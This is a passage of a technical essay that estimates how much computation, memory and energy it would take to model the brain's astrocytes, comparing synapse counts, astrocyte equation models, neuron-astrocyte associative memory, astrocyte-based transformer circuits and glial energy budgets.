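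Synapses are harder to count, and two methods give different answers for the cortex alone. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* reports that the cortex holds about 20% of the brain's neurons and that each cortical neuron has about 7,000 synapses, which gives 86 billion × 0.2 × 7,000 = 1.2e14 synapses. The same review gives the cortex an area of 1,820 square centimeters and a thickness of 2.7 millimeters, for a volume of 491 cubic centimeters. Vasile and colleagues give densities of 1.4 billion synapses per cubic millimeter for human tissue and 1.1 billion for rodent tissue, so that volume would hold 5.4e14 to 6.9e14 synapses. The second method gives about five times as many, so it makes sense to keep Carlsmith's full range of 1e14 to 1e15 for the whole brain.

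Dividing that range by 2e10 astrocytes gives an average of 5,000 to 50,000 synapses per astrocyte. The average is lower than the rat figure partly because it includes astrocytes in white matter, which consists mostly of axons and has no synapses.

### Four budgets

The table applies the first part of the formula to four models, each updated 10 times per second. The last column compares each result with the central baseline of 1e15 FLOP/s.

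| Model | Units | FLOP per update | FLOP/s | Compared with 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One control value per astrocyte | 2e10 | 10 | 2e12 | 0.2% |
| One set of Li-Rinzel equations per astrocyte | 2e10 | 100 | 2e13 | 2% |
| 1,000 sets of Li-Rinzel equations per astrocyte | 2e13 | 100 | 2e16 | 2,000% |
| One value per synapse | 1e14 to 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1,000% to 10,000% |

10 FLOP is a generous allowance for the control value, because the leaky sum and its gain took only 4. The remaining 6 could cover a threshold or a second time constant.

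The model with 1,000 compartments has one compartment for every 5 to 50 synapses, about as many as may share a leaflet. It needs about as much computation as a model with one value per synapse, because it has fewer units but does ten times as much arithmetic for each.

With Euler's method, the Li-Rinzel equations need about 100 updates per second, which raises the totals for the two Li-Rinzel models to 2e14 and 2e17. A more accurate method could take longer steps, but it would evaluate the equations several times per step, so it might not save much computation.

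None of these totals includes signals that pass directly between astrocytes. If each astrocyte exchanges calcium and IP3 with four neighbors, at 18 FLOP per update and 10 updates per second, the exchange adds 2e10 × 18 × 10 = 3.6e12 FLOP/s. Connecting every astrocyte to every other one would add far more, because 4e20 connections at 2 FLOP each per update would need 8e21 FLOP/s.

Real astrocytes connect mainly to their neighbors, and some evidence suggests that artificial networks lose little when their astrocytes do the same. *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) trained artificial networks with one astrocyte for every three neurons. Networks whose astrocytes interacted only with their nearest neighbors learned about as fast as fully connected ones and reached about the same performance. Performance suffered only when the connections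 became too sparse for signals to cross the network.

Memory is a separate constraint that FLOP/s does not measure. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the speed of connections between processors. At 4 bytes per number, storing one control value per astrocyte takes 80 gigabytes. The model with 1,000 compartments per astrocyte takes 240 terabytes, because it stores three numbers for each compartment. One value per synapse takes 400 to 4,000 terabytes, as much as storing the synaptic weights at the same precision.

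### Sensing spikes can take more computation than calcium

Between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes pass through the brain's synapses every second. Sensing each spike and applying the feedback takes 2 FLOP, for a total of 2e13 to 2e15 FLOP/s.

Simulating calcium with one set of Li-Rinzel equations per astrocyte takes 2e13 FLOP/s at 10 updates per second. The links to the synapses need between 1 and 100 times as much computation as this, or between 0.1 and 10 times as much if the calcium is updated 100 times per second. Simulating the calcium more efficiently would therefore reduce the total only slightly if spikes are frequent.

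The links add proportionally more computation when the baseline treats the synapse as simple. Two extra FLOP per spike for the astrocyte increase the computation for transmission by 200% if the baseline allows one FLOP per spike, but by only 2% if it allows 100. The number of spikes doesn't affect these percentages because it multiplies both amounts. In the middle of Carlsmith's ranges, with 1e14 spikes per second and 10 FLOP for each, transmission takes 1e15 FLOP/s and the links take 2e14, or 20% as much.

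The links cost half as much if the baseline already includes the multiplication that applies the feedback.

Sensing could also take much less computation if an astrocyte tracked only how active the nearby neurons were. The network in *Astrocytes mediate analogous memory in a multi-layer neuron-astrocytic network* (2021) has 22,801 neurons and 2,500 astrocytes, and each astrocyte interacts with the 16 neurons around it. A neuron therefore interacts with about two astrocytes on average (2,500 × 16 ÷ 22,801 = 1.8). If each of 1e11 human neurons sent its spikes to two astrocytes and fired 0.1 to 1 times per second, sensing would take 2e10 to 2e11 additions per second, 500 to 5,000 times fewer than adding up spikes at every synapse.

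The shortcut would lose information that a real astrocyte has. Axons often end far from the cell body, so the astrocytes around a neuron's endings may differ from those around its cell body. A model that ignored this would send many signals to the wrong astrocytes, so it is safer to count one addition for each spike through a synapse.

### Comparing models of similar detail

The percentage that astrocytes add depends as much on the neuron model as on the astrocyte model. The next table divides the four astrocyte budgets by the compute required for each of three neuron models, using Carlsmith's totals for 1e11 neurons. Both the astrocyte and neuron figures leave out synapses, so the links are excluded.

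| Astrocyte model | Simple artificial neurons (1e13) | Izhikevich neurons (1e15) | Hodgkin-Huxley neurons (1e17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control value per astrocyte (2e12) | 20% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| One Li-Rinzel set per astrocyte (2e13) | 200% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 Li-Rinzel sets per astrocyte (2e16) | 200,000% | 2,000% | 20% |
| One value per synapse (1e16 to 1e17) | 100,000% to 1,000,000% | 1,000% to 10,000% | 10% to 100% |

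When astrocytes and neurons are modeled in similar detail, astrocytes add a modest percentage to the neurons' computation. The simplest astrocytes add 20% to the simplest neurons, Li-Rinzel astrocytes add 2% to Izhikevich neurons, and astrocytes with 1,000 compartments add 20% to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. If the Li-Rinzel equations are updated 100 times per second, the last two figures rise to 20% and 200%.

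Modeling astrocytes and neurons at different levels of detail can produce almost any estimate of the astrocytes' share of computation. Astrocytes with 1,000 compartments need 2,000 times as much computation as simple artificial neurons, while one control value per astrocyte adds a negligible amount to the computation needed for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. A percentage alone doesn't show which levels of detail were compared.

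Even the comparison with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons overstates the astrocytes' relative share, because that model treats the whole neuron as a single compartment with one voltage. It would be fairer to compare an astrocyte with 1,000 compartments to a neuron whose branches also have their own voltages. Carlsmith discusses a study by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of such a neuron model. The network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain. The 2e16 FLOP/s for detailed astrocytes would be 0.001% of that.

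Carlsmith does not treat that figure as strong evidence that the brain needs so much computation, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. The figure is still useful for comparisons, because it warns that anyone who argues that a model must include the fine structure of astrocytes should have a reason for leaving out the fine structure of neurons.

A comparison can model astrocytes and neurons at different levels of detail if evidence supports each level. The experiments on behavior favor one or a few slow control signals per astrocyte, whichever neuron model is right. Pairing a control signal with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would be reasonable if there were good evidence that the brain's abilities depend on the separate ion currents. It would not be reasonable to choose detailed astrocytes because they are possible and simple neurons because they are convenient.

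### Two million synapses per astrocyte

*Crosstalk Between Astrocytes and Microglia* states that one astrocyte contacts nearly 2 million synapses in the human brain, a number many papers repeat. Multiplying it by the number of astrocytes gives 2e6 × 2e10 = 4e16 synapses, which is 40 to 400 times as many as the brain has. Updating one value per synapse 10 times per second, at 10 FLOP per update, would then take 4e18 FLOP/s instead of the 1e16 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the actual number of synapses.

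Vasile and colleagues explain that the number of synapses a human astrocyte covers was estimated from the size of its territory, not counted directly. Oberheim and colleagues measured protoplasmic astrocytes, the most common type in the brain, and found that their territories averaged 142.6 micrometers across in humans and 56 in rodents, which makes the human territory about 16.5 times as large by volume. Synapse density is similar in humans and rodents, and a rodent astrocyte covers 20,000 to 120,000 synapses. From this they estimated that a human astrocyte covers between 270,000 and 2 million. The upper figure is 120,000 × 16.5 = 1.98 million.

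The estimate is reasonable for a cell of that size. A sphere 142.6 micrometers across has a volume of 0.0015 cubic millimeters, which would hold 1.7 to 2.1 million synapses at the densities that Vasile and colleagues give.

But most human astrocytes cannot be that large. If 2e10 of them each filled such a sphere, they would take up about 30 liters, while the brain's volume is 1.35 liters. The neocortex has room for about 320 million spheres of that size, but it contains 15 to 24 times as many astrocytes according to the direct counts.

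The more likely explanation for this is that the measured cells were much larger than average. Heavy overlap between the cells could also explain it, but Oberheim's team found that neighboring human territories shared an average of only 205 square micrometers, about 1% of the cross-section of one territory.

Dividing the neocortex's synapses by its astrocytes gives a better average for the number of synapses per astrocyte. The result is about 70,000 to 140,000 with the higher synapse count of 5.4e14 to 6.9e14, and 15,000 to 25,000 with the lower count of 1.2e14. Some astrocytes may well cover a million or more, but others must then cover fewer than average.

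Even the lower end of Oberheim's range, 270,000 synapses per astrocyte, is too high for a whole-brain average. With 2e10 astrocytes, it would give 5.4e15 synapses, more than the brain has. The rat figure of 140,000 is also too high, since it would give 2.8e15. The upper estimate of 27,000 microdomains per rat astrocyte is likewise too high for an average human astrocyte, which has 5,000 to 50,000 synapses and so would have about 950 to 9,500 microdomains at the 0.19 per synapse used in that estimate. The detailed budget therefore uses 1,000 compartments per astrocyte, although the true number could be several times higher.

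### A detailed synapse model copied across the brain

Another way to reach an enormous total is to take a model of one synapse and run a copy for every synapse in the brain. *A Mathematical Model of Tripartite Synapse* (Tewari and Majumdar, 2012) describes a model that could easily be misused this way. The model simulates a spike in the sending neuron, the resulting glutamate release, the astrocyte's calcium response, the glutamate the astrocyte then releases, and the effect on later spikes. In the simulation, the average chance that a spike released transmitter rose from about 0.25 to 0.35 once the astrocyte became active. An earlier experiment on rat brain slices had found a rise from 0.24 to 0.33.

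The model has 22 differential equations, and a program updates all of them every 0.05 milliseconds with Euler's method. Suppose each equation takes only 5 FLOP per step, three to work out the rate of change and two to apply it. This is a low estimate because several equations contain powers or exponentials. The total is then:

- **One synapse:** 22 × 5 × 20,000 steps = 2.2e6 FLOP/s
- **All synapses:** 2.2e6 × 1e14 to 1e15 = 2.2e20 to 2.2e21 FLOP/s

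That is at least 200,000 times the central baseline. It is also 22,000 times the budget for one astrocyte value per synapse. Updating 20,000 times per second instead of 10 accounts for a factor of 2,000, and doing more arithmetic per update accounts for the remaining factor of 11.

Some of the equations need these short time steps. Glutamate in the synaptic gap clears with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, so Euler's method fails for it if the steps are longer than 0.2 milliseconds. But the astrocyte's calcium and IP3 change over seconds, and the three gates in its release machinery close with time constants of 2.5 seconds, 1 second and 100 milliseconds. The program recomputes the slowest gate 50,000 times in the 2.5 seconds it takes to close by about two-thirds.

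Updating the slow equations less often removes most of that computation. Six equations describe the astrocyte's calcium, IP3, receptor gate and three release gates. At 5 FLOP each and 20,000 updates per second, they take 600,000 FLOP/s per synapse, or 6e19 to 6e20 FLOP/s for the brain. At 100 updates per second, which is enough for the 100-millisecond gate, the brain's total falls to 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Using one set of equations per astrocyte instead of one per synapse reduces it further, to 6e13 FLOP/s.

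The last step saves even more computation than the slower clock, but it changes what the model can do, because the synapses around an astrocyte no longer get separate signals.

Copying the model for every synapse also repeats work unrelated to astrocytes. The model uses the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to generate the incoming spikes. A neuron sends the same spike to all its synapses, so the copies would calculate each spike 1,000 to 10,000 times.

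Tewari and Majumdar had no reason to avoid any of this, because they were studying a single synapse and could wait for the results. Their program took about 8.5 seconds to simulate one second. We can't infer the operation count from that run time either. At 2.2 million FLOP per simulated second, the computer performed about 260,000 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what its 2.8-gigahertz processor could do. Most of the run time was probably MATLAB overhead rather than arithmetic.

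The network in *Astrocytes mediate analogous memory in a multi-layer neuron-astrocytic network* updates its neurons and astrocytes every 0.1 milliseconds, as NEST does by default, using a method that evaluates the equations four times per step. At 100 FLOP per evaluation, each astrocyte would need 400 FLOP per step, with 10,000 steps per second. 2e10 astrocytes would then need 2e10 × 400 × 10,000 = 8e16 FLOP/s, 4,000 times the 2e13 FLOP/s budgeted for the same number of cells.

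### Which inputs matter most

The sensitivity table starts from one set of Li-Rinzel equations per astrocyte, updated 10 times per second, plus 2 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, at 1e14 such spikes per second. The starting total is 2e13 + 2e14 = 2.2e14 FLOP/s, or 22% of the central baseline. Each row changes only one input.

Better counts of human astrocytes would hardly change this estimate, because the astrocytes' own equations are a small part of the total. The number of separate values per astrocyte matters far more, and so does the update rate if a model runs astrocytes as fast as neurons.

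The row for spikes exaggerates the effect on the percentage because more spikes would also raise the baseline. The table holds the baseline at 1e15 FLOP/s so that the rows are easy to compare.

| Input changed | New value | Astrocyte term (FLOP/s) | Compared with 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting values | 2.2e14 | 22% |
| Number of glia | 40 to 130 billion | 2.1e14 to 2.3e14 | 21% to 23% |
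| Astrocytes as a share of glia | 17% to 57% | 2.2e14 to 2.6e14 | 22% to 26% |
| FLOP per update | 10 to 1,000 | 2e14 to 4e14 | 20% to 40% |
| Updates per second | 100 | 4e14 | 40% |
| FLOP per spike for sensing and feedback | 0 to 1 | 2e13 to 1.2e14 | 2% to 12% |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 to 1e15 | 4e13 to 2e15 | 4% to 200% |
| Li-Rinzel sets per astrocyte | 1,000 | 2e16 | 2,000% |
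| Updates per second | 20,000, as in Tewari and Majumdar | 4e16 | 4,000% |
| Astrocyte model | One 10-FLOP value per synapse | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1,000% to 10,000% |

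## Assumptions that would make astrocytes expensive

The largest budgets so far came from giving every synapse its own astrocyte value. The total would be far larger if each value also depended directly on every other value in the same cell, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025) proposed such a model in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*. Its extra connections let a network store many more memories, which makes the model the best theoretical argument for a large astrocyte term.

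### Memories stored between an astrocyte's branches

An associative memory is a network that recovers a whole stored pattern from a partial or damaged copy. The classic example is the Hopfield network, whose activity settles into the stored pattern closest to its starting state.

The new model has N neurons, a synapse between every pair, and one astrocyte with a separate branch around each synapse. Leaving out constants, its equations are:

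- **Neuron:** rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + sum over j of g(sᵢⱼ) × φ(xⱼ)
- **Synapse:** rate of change of sᵢⱼ = −sᵢⱼ + φ(xᵢ) × φ(xⱼ) + ψ(pᵢⱼ)
- **Branch:** rate of change of pᵢⱼ = −pᵢⱼ + sum over k and l of Tᵢⱼₖₗ × ψ(pₖₗ) + g(sᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, sᵢⱼ is the state of the synapse between neurons i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the calcium level in the astrocyte branch around that synapse. The function φ turns a voltage into a firing rate, g turns a synapse's state into its strength, and ψ turns a calcium level into its effect on the synapse and on other branches.

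The memories are stored in the coefficients Tᵢⱼₖₗ, each of which sets how strongly calcium in the branch at synapse kl affects the branch at synapse ij. If a memory assigns each neuron a value of +1 or −1, storing it means adding the product of the values of neurons i, j, k and l to Tᵢⱼₖₗ. Once the network settles, the strength of the synapse between i and j also depends on the activity of k and l, so the astrocyte in effect creates synapses that join four neurons.

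Suppose the network has 100 neurons, and the program scores each memory by multiplying its values by the neurons' current values and adding up the results. A perfect match scores 100, while an unrelated memory typically scores about 10 or −10. An ordinary Hopfield network in effect compares the squares of these scores, 10,000 against 100, while the four-neuron version compares their fourth powers, 100 million against 10,000. The right memory stands out more clearly, so the network can store many more memories and still retrieve the right one. Its capacity grows as N³ instead of N, where N is the number of neurons. Ignoring constant factors, 100 neurons could store a million memories instead of a hundred.

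The simulations show that the model can retrieve memories, but they don't test how many it can store. The preprint *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) describes a network of 768 neurons that stored 25 images, far fewer memories than it had neurons. A second network, trained by a standard machine learning method, learned to complete pictures that had about 40% of their pixels hidden.

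Kozachkov and colleagues predict that hindering the diffusion of calcium inside astrocytes would significantly impair recall. If recall were unaffected, that would count strongly against the model. If it were impaired, the cause would be less clear, because calcium has many other functions in the cell. MIT News' *Overlooked cells might explain the human brain's huge storage capacity* suggests a more precise experiment: manipulating the connections between branches and observing the effect on memory. The most convincing result would be that changing a few connections erased one memory and left the others intact.

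Yamamoto and Takano present the model alongside Williamson's evidence on astrocyte engrams. That evidence concerns whole cells, so it cannot show whether the connections between astrocyte branches store anything.

### The cost of connecting every branch to every other

An average human astrocyte touches 5,000 to 50,000 synapses. With 10,000 branches, one for each synapse of a 100-neuron network, T has 10,000 × 10,000 = 1e8 coefficients. If 2e10 astrocytes each use all their coefficients 10 times per second, they perform 1e8 × 2e10 × 10 = 2e19 multiplications per second. Summing the results takes as many additions, for a total of 4e19 FLOP/s, or 40,000 times the central baseline.

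The table compares this with two simpler arrangements. It counts only the connections between branches, not each branch's own equation.

| What each of 10,000 branches responds to | FLOP per update of one cell | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Every other branch, with separate coefficients | 2e8 | 4e19 |
| Four neighbors | 80,000 | 1.6e16 |
| The average of the whole cell | 40,000 | 8e15 |

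Limiting the connections to four neighbors reduces the computation by a factor of 2,500. Updating less often has a much smaller effect. Even with one update every 10 seconds, the fully connected version would need 4e17 FLOP/s, 400 times the baseline.

Mistakes in the number of branches also matter more than before. A range of 5,000 to 50,000 synapses per astrocyte gives 1e19 to 1e21 FLOP/s. Kozachkov and colleagues mention a million synapses per astrocyte, which is far too high for an average cell and would bring the total to 4e23 FLOP/s.

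MIT News describes the model as energy efficient because it stores a lot of information per computational unit. Each synapse and each branch counts as one unit, so roughly N² units store N³ memories. The advantage disappears when operations are counted instead, because each update uses N⁴ coefficients, or N per stored memory. An ordinary Hopfield network has the same ratio, since it uses N² weights to store about N memories. The astrocyte version would let the brain store more with the same cells, but a computer would do no less arithmetic per memory.

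### What calcium diffusion allows

Calcium spreads too slowly to connect all the branches within a tenth of a second. At the 23 micrometers per second that Newman and Zahs measured for waves in the retina, it would travel 2.3 micrometers between updates. A sphere of that radius holds about 0.08% of the volume of an astrocyte 50 micrometers across, or about eight of its 10,000 branches. A model with connections between neighboring branches can therefore represent the spread during one update, and the signal can travel farther over later updates, as it does in the cell.

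Diffusion also can't set 1e8 coefficients independently. Calcium traveling between two distant branches has to pass through the parts of the cell in between, so changing one link between neighboring compartments affects many pairs of branches at once. A branching tree of 10,000 compartments has only 9,999 such links.

Another problem is that the storage rule makes some coefficients negative, which means a rise in calcium in one branch should lower it in another. Diffusion alone cannot do that, because extra calcium flowing out of one branch can only raise the level elsewhere.

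Kozachkov and colleagues leave room for more complex transport, perhaps involving other molecules such as protein kinase A, an enzyme that carries signals inside cells. They also acknowledge that future experiments will have to determine whether every branch can communicate directly with every other. That assumption gives the model its large capacity, but it also means the model requires a lot of computation. If only nearby branches interact, the equations still settle, but the capacity falls sharply. They estimate that the number of memories the network can store is then the number of neurons times the number of connections per branch. With 100 neurons and four connections per branch, it could store about 400 memories instead of a million.

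### Recalling the same memories with less arithmetic

Simulating a fully connected astrocyte might not require modeling all of its connections. Kozachkov and colleagues derive an equation that has variables only for the neurons and settles on the same memories. For each memory, a program running this equation scores how well the memory matches the neurons' current activity, cubes the score and uses the result to push the neurons toward that memory. This takes about 4 FLOP per neuron per memory.

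For the network of 768 neurons and 25 images, the neuron-only equation takes 4 × 768 × 25 = 76,800 FLOP per update. Applying every coefficient of T would take about 7e11 FLOP, roughly 9 million times as much. The neuron-only equation doesn't reproduce the astrocyte's calcium or how long recall takes, so it would not suit a study of the cells. But an estimate based on the brain's abilities mainly requires the network to recall the right memory in time.

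The shortcut stops helping when the network is nearly full. With 100 neurons and a million memories, the shortcut takes 4e8 FLOP per update, twice as many as using T directly. So the high estimate depends on astrocytes holding very many memories. If 2e10 astrocytes each stored a million patterns of 100 bits, they would hold 2e18 bits. Filling that store over 80 years, or about 2.5e9 seconds, would mean adding 800 million bits every second, equivalent to 160 high-definition video streams at 5 million bits per second each.

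Astrocytes seem more likely to use much less of their memory capacity. With 1,000 memories per astrocyte, the neuron-only equation would need 4 × 100 × 1,000 = 400,000 FLOP per update. At 10 updates per second, the brain's total would be 8e16 FLOP/s, which is still large but 500 times less than in the fully connected version.

The picture-completion network in the preprint avoided most of the connections in another way. It had 12,288 neurons, so a separate coefficient for every pair of branches would have required about 2e16 coefficients. Kozachkov and colleagues instead used one calcium value for all the branches that shared a sending neuron, which left 1.5e8 coefficients. The network still learned the task, but it is a simpler model, and its success is not evidence for or against the N³ capacity.

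### Astrocytes and a transformer's attention step

In a related proposal, the astrocyte's task takes much less computation. *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov, 2023) describes a circuit that approximates a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. In the attention step, it compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens and turns the match scores into positive weights. It then divides those weights by their total so that they add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. The astrocyte in the circuit supplies that total.

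The circuit has input, hidden and output neurons, with an astrocyte around the synapses between the hidden and output layers. It works in two phases:

1. **Writing:** The tokens arrive one at a time. Synapses store the association between each key and its value, and the astrocyte's connections from the hidden neurons keep a running total of the keys.
2. **Reading:** A query activates the hidden neurons. Calcium rises in the astrocyte's branches and evens out across the cell, and the circuit divides the strength of every synapse by this shared level.

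The calculation needs only one calcium value for the whole astrocyte. If the hidden layer has m neurons and the output layer has 100, applying the synaptic weights to a query takes 200 × m FLOP. Calculating the astrocyte's value takes 2 × m FLOP, or 1% as many.

The associative memory model becomes a version of this circuit if every coefficient in T equals 1. Each branch then affects all the others equally, and plain diffusion brings them to the same calcium level. A program can add up the calcium once and use the average for every branch instead of calculating the 1e8 pairs. Full connection within a cell therefore takes a lot of computation only if the connections differ in ways that a simpler formula can't capture.

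Kozachkov and colleagues tested the 2023 circuit with weights from trained language and vision transformers. With enough hidden neurons, the astrocyte's calcium closely followed the totals that the transformers used. This confirms the mathematics but is not evidence that the brain works this way. They also showed that an inhibitory neuron could do the division instead of the astrocyte, although researchers dispute whether inhibition in the brain can divide signals like this.

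Timing is a more serious problem. Some astrocytes respond within a few hundred milliseconds, but rapid writing would require the connections from neurons to astrocytes to change in less than a second, and nobody had observed that. The circuit also needs a new calcium level for each query, but many calcium events last several seconds and would overlap with the next query.

*Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (Vivet and Arenas, 2026) describes a Hopfield-type network in which astrocyte gains compete with one another. Once the network settles, it divides the gains among the stored patterns using the same formula as attention. When the network held many similar memories, it retrieved them more accurately than a classical Hopfield network or recent neuron-astrocyte models, so competition between gains may provide some of the benefit without a separate coefficient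 for every pair of branches.

### What artificial networks gain from astrocyte-like units

Engineers have built on the attention circuit to see whether astrocyte-like features improve machine learning. Mia, Bal and Sengupta (2023), in *Delving Deeper Into Astromorphic Transformers*, added a calcium response that levels off as input increases and information about the distance between tokens. They trained three networks: their own, an ordinary transformer, and a version of the 2023 circuit without these features. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a network predicts text, so lower is better.

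| Task | Ordinary transformer | Circuit without the features | Circuit with the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging movie reviews | 88.9% correct | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Classifying images | 97.4% correct | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Predicting text | Perplexity 73.4 | 123.3 | 33.8 |

The network also learned faster with the new features, reaching 85% accuracy on the reviews after 16 passes through the data instead of 54. The comparison on text was weak because the circuit without the features became unstable during training, and an older type of network scored 58.8, better than the ordinary transformer.

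The network's arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while that of ordinary attention grows with the square of that number. The reduction comes from an existing shortcut called linear attention, not from the astrocyte features. Mia and colleagues add that a practical version doesn't need detailed molecular modeling.

*RMAAT* (Mia, Bal and Sengupta, 2026) adapted the design to longer inputs by processing them in segments and passing a compressed memory from each segment to the next. On a document retrieval task, the adapted network was 83.2% accurate and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory, while a comparable transformer was 79.3% accurate and used 18.3 gigabytes. Most of the memory saving came from a training method that recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them. A network with the same training method and compression, but without the astrocyte-like attention, also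 used about 3.4 gigabytes and was 79.2% accurate. The astrocyte-like attention therefore seems to improve accuracy but not memory use.

*Astrocyte Biocomputing* (O'Neill, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) argues that astrocytes act as slow controllers of groups of synapses. One of its algorithms trains a network by making small changes to its synapses and measuring the effect on the error. Random changes make this slow, so an astrocyte-like subnetwork proposes better ones. With these proposals, a network with 550,000 parameters learned to classify images as accurately as one trained by the standard method. However, the researchers used backpropagation, the method they were trying to replace, to work out the proposed changes. The test shows that good proposals speed up learning, but not that astrocyte-like units can find them on their own.

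A second algorithm gives the controllers slow rhythms that change which parts of the network work together. It improved the detection of unusual readings in three sets of machine data. Scores, which have a maximum of 1 and are lowered by both missed events and false alarms, rose from 0.676 to 0.831, from 0.792 to 0.871 and from 0.318 to 0.694. The last two beat the best earlier results, but the first remained below an earlier result of 0.956. One of the researchers, Wolfgang Losert, founded the company Astrocomputing.AI, so the team has a commercial interest in the approach.

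These systems provide little support for a large astrocyte term because their astrocyte-like parts mostly calculate averages, follow simple rules or control many synapses together. O'Neill and colleagues leave open whether one real astrocyte can push different synapses in different directions at once. If it can, and the brain depends on this ability, a model would need more values per cell, though not necessarily a connection between every pair.

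### Fast signals at every leaflet

The astrocyte term could also be large if leaflets used signals that today's calcium recordings are too slow to detect. The earlier estimate of 0.19 leaflet regions per synapse gives about 2e13 to 2e14 regions for the whole brain. Updating each one 1,000 times per second, at 100 FLOP per update, would take 2e18 to 2e19 FLOP/s.

Simulations by Savtchenko's team, in which calcium channels opened only a few milliseconds apart, give some reason to take this seriously. But to show that such fast changes affect synapses, researchers would need much faster recordings from leaflets and an experiment in which removing the fast part of the signal changed transmission or learning.

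Even then, an event-driven model could update a leaflet only when a spike arrived. If calcium only decayed between spikes, one formula would give the amount left. Carlsmith allows at most 100 FLOP for each spike's direct effect at a synapse. If each leaflet update also took 100 FLOP, 1e13 to 1e15 spikes per second would require 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The model would also have to include calcium events that occur without spikes, but it could treat those as occasional events too.

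### Storing and moving one value per synapse

An astrocyte model could also have to move a lot of data. If each synapse has one 4-byte astrocyte value, and a program reads and rewrites it 10 times per second, the program moves 8 × 10 = 80 bytes per second for each synapse. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the total is 8e15 to 8e16 bytes per second.

The V100 processor that Mia and colleagues used has 16 gigabytes of memory, and the table shows how many V100s would be needed just to store the values. The last row covers the coefficients in T, which the program reads at each update but does not rewrite.

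| What the model stores | Storage (bytes) | Data moved per second (bytes) | V100s needed for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per astrocyte | 8e10 | 1.6e12 | 5 |
| One value per synapse | 4e14 to 4e15 | 8e15 to 8e16 | 25,000 to 250,000 |
| One coefficient per pair of branches | 8e18 | 8e19 | 500 million |

Memory is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic for the model with one value per synapse. Its arithmetic, 1e16 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would take 100 to 1,000 V100s working at full speed. Moving its data would take 8,000 to 80,000, assuming each could transfer 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory.

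If the program reads and rewrites a synaptic weight only when a spike arrives, the weights require moving 8e13 to 8e15 bytes per second, a hundredth to a tenth as much as the astrocyte values require.

Storing each value in 1 byte instead of 4 would cut both storage and data movement to a quarter, if the lower precision is good enough. Keeping one value per leaflet region instead of one per synapse would reduce both by another factor of five. Together, these changes would bring storage down to between 19 and 190 terabytes. Updating values only when an event occurs would further reduce data movement, but not storage.

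Without these savings, one astrocyte value per synapse would double the storage needed for the synaptic weights, whereas one value per astrocyte would add at most 0.02%.

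## Checking the result against energy use and earlier estimates

Astrocytes added about 22% to the central baseline, assuming one set of Li-Rinzel equations per astrocyte and 2 FLOP for each spike through a synapse. We can check that figure against energy use, because a cell that computes a lot might be expected to use a lot of energy. We can also check it against earlier estimates, if we compare the reasoning behind them as well as the numbers.

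### How much energy astrocytes use

Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated how rodent gray matter, the tissue that holds most synapses, uses its signaling energy. They worked out how many ions cross cell membranes during each kind of signal, then how much ATP the cells need to pump them back, with one ATP molecule needed to pump out three sodium ions. Spikes used 47% of the energy, the receiving neurons' responses to glutamate 34%, maintaining the resting voltage across cell membranes 13%, and recycling glutamate 3%.

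Glia accounted for only about 5% of the estimated energy use. The calculation pairs each neuron with one glial cell, which uses 1.02e8 ATP molecules per second to maintain its resting voltage and about 0.75e8 to take up and process glutamate. The pair uses 32.9e8, so the glial share is (1.02 + 0.75) ÷ 32.9 = 5.4%. A count of mitochondria in the visual cortex also suggests a small glial share, with 2% of them in glia.

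That share depends on the firing rate. Attwell and Laughlin assumed 4 spikes per second, well above Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1. Each spike, including its effects, uses 7.1e8 ATP molecules. At one spike per second, the pair would use 7.1e8 + 3.4e8 + 1.0e8 = 11.5e8 ATP molecules per second, and the glial resting voltage alone would account for 9% of that. Peter Lennie, whose work Carlsmith used for firing rates, estimated that maintaining the glial resting voltage takes 10% of all energy used in the neocortex.

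Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain*, took measurements in living people instead, using a scanner that detects signals from phosphorus, which ATP contains. *In vivo X-Nuclear MRS Imaging Methods for Quantitative Assessment of Neuroenergetic Biomarkers* explains the principle. When researchers suppress the signal from one of the phosphorus atoms in ATP, the signal from free phosphate also drops, because phosphate and ATP keep turning into each other. Researchers can calculate the speed of the reaction from the size of the drop.

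The scanner cannot separate one cell type from another, so the team measured gray and white matter separately. They assumed that a neuron uses about the same energy in either tissue, and that a non-neuronal cell does too. The two tissues contain different mixtures of cells, which gives two equations with two unknowns:

- **Gray matter:** energy = (neurons × energy per neuron) + (other cells × energy per other cell)
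- **White matter:** the same equation, with its own energy and cell counts

Zhu and colleagues concluded that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neurons would then account for 96% of the energy used in cortical gray matter and 68% in white matter. Those shares correspond to about 1.4 non-neuronal cells per neuron in gray matter and 16 in white matter.

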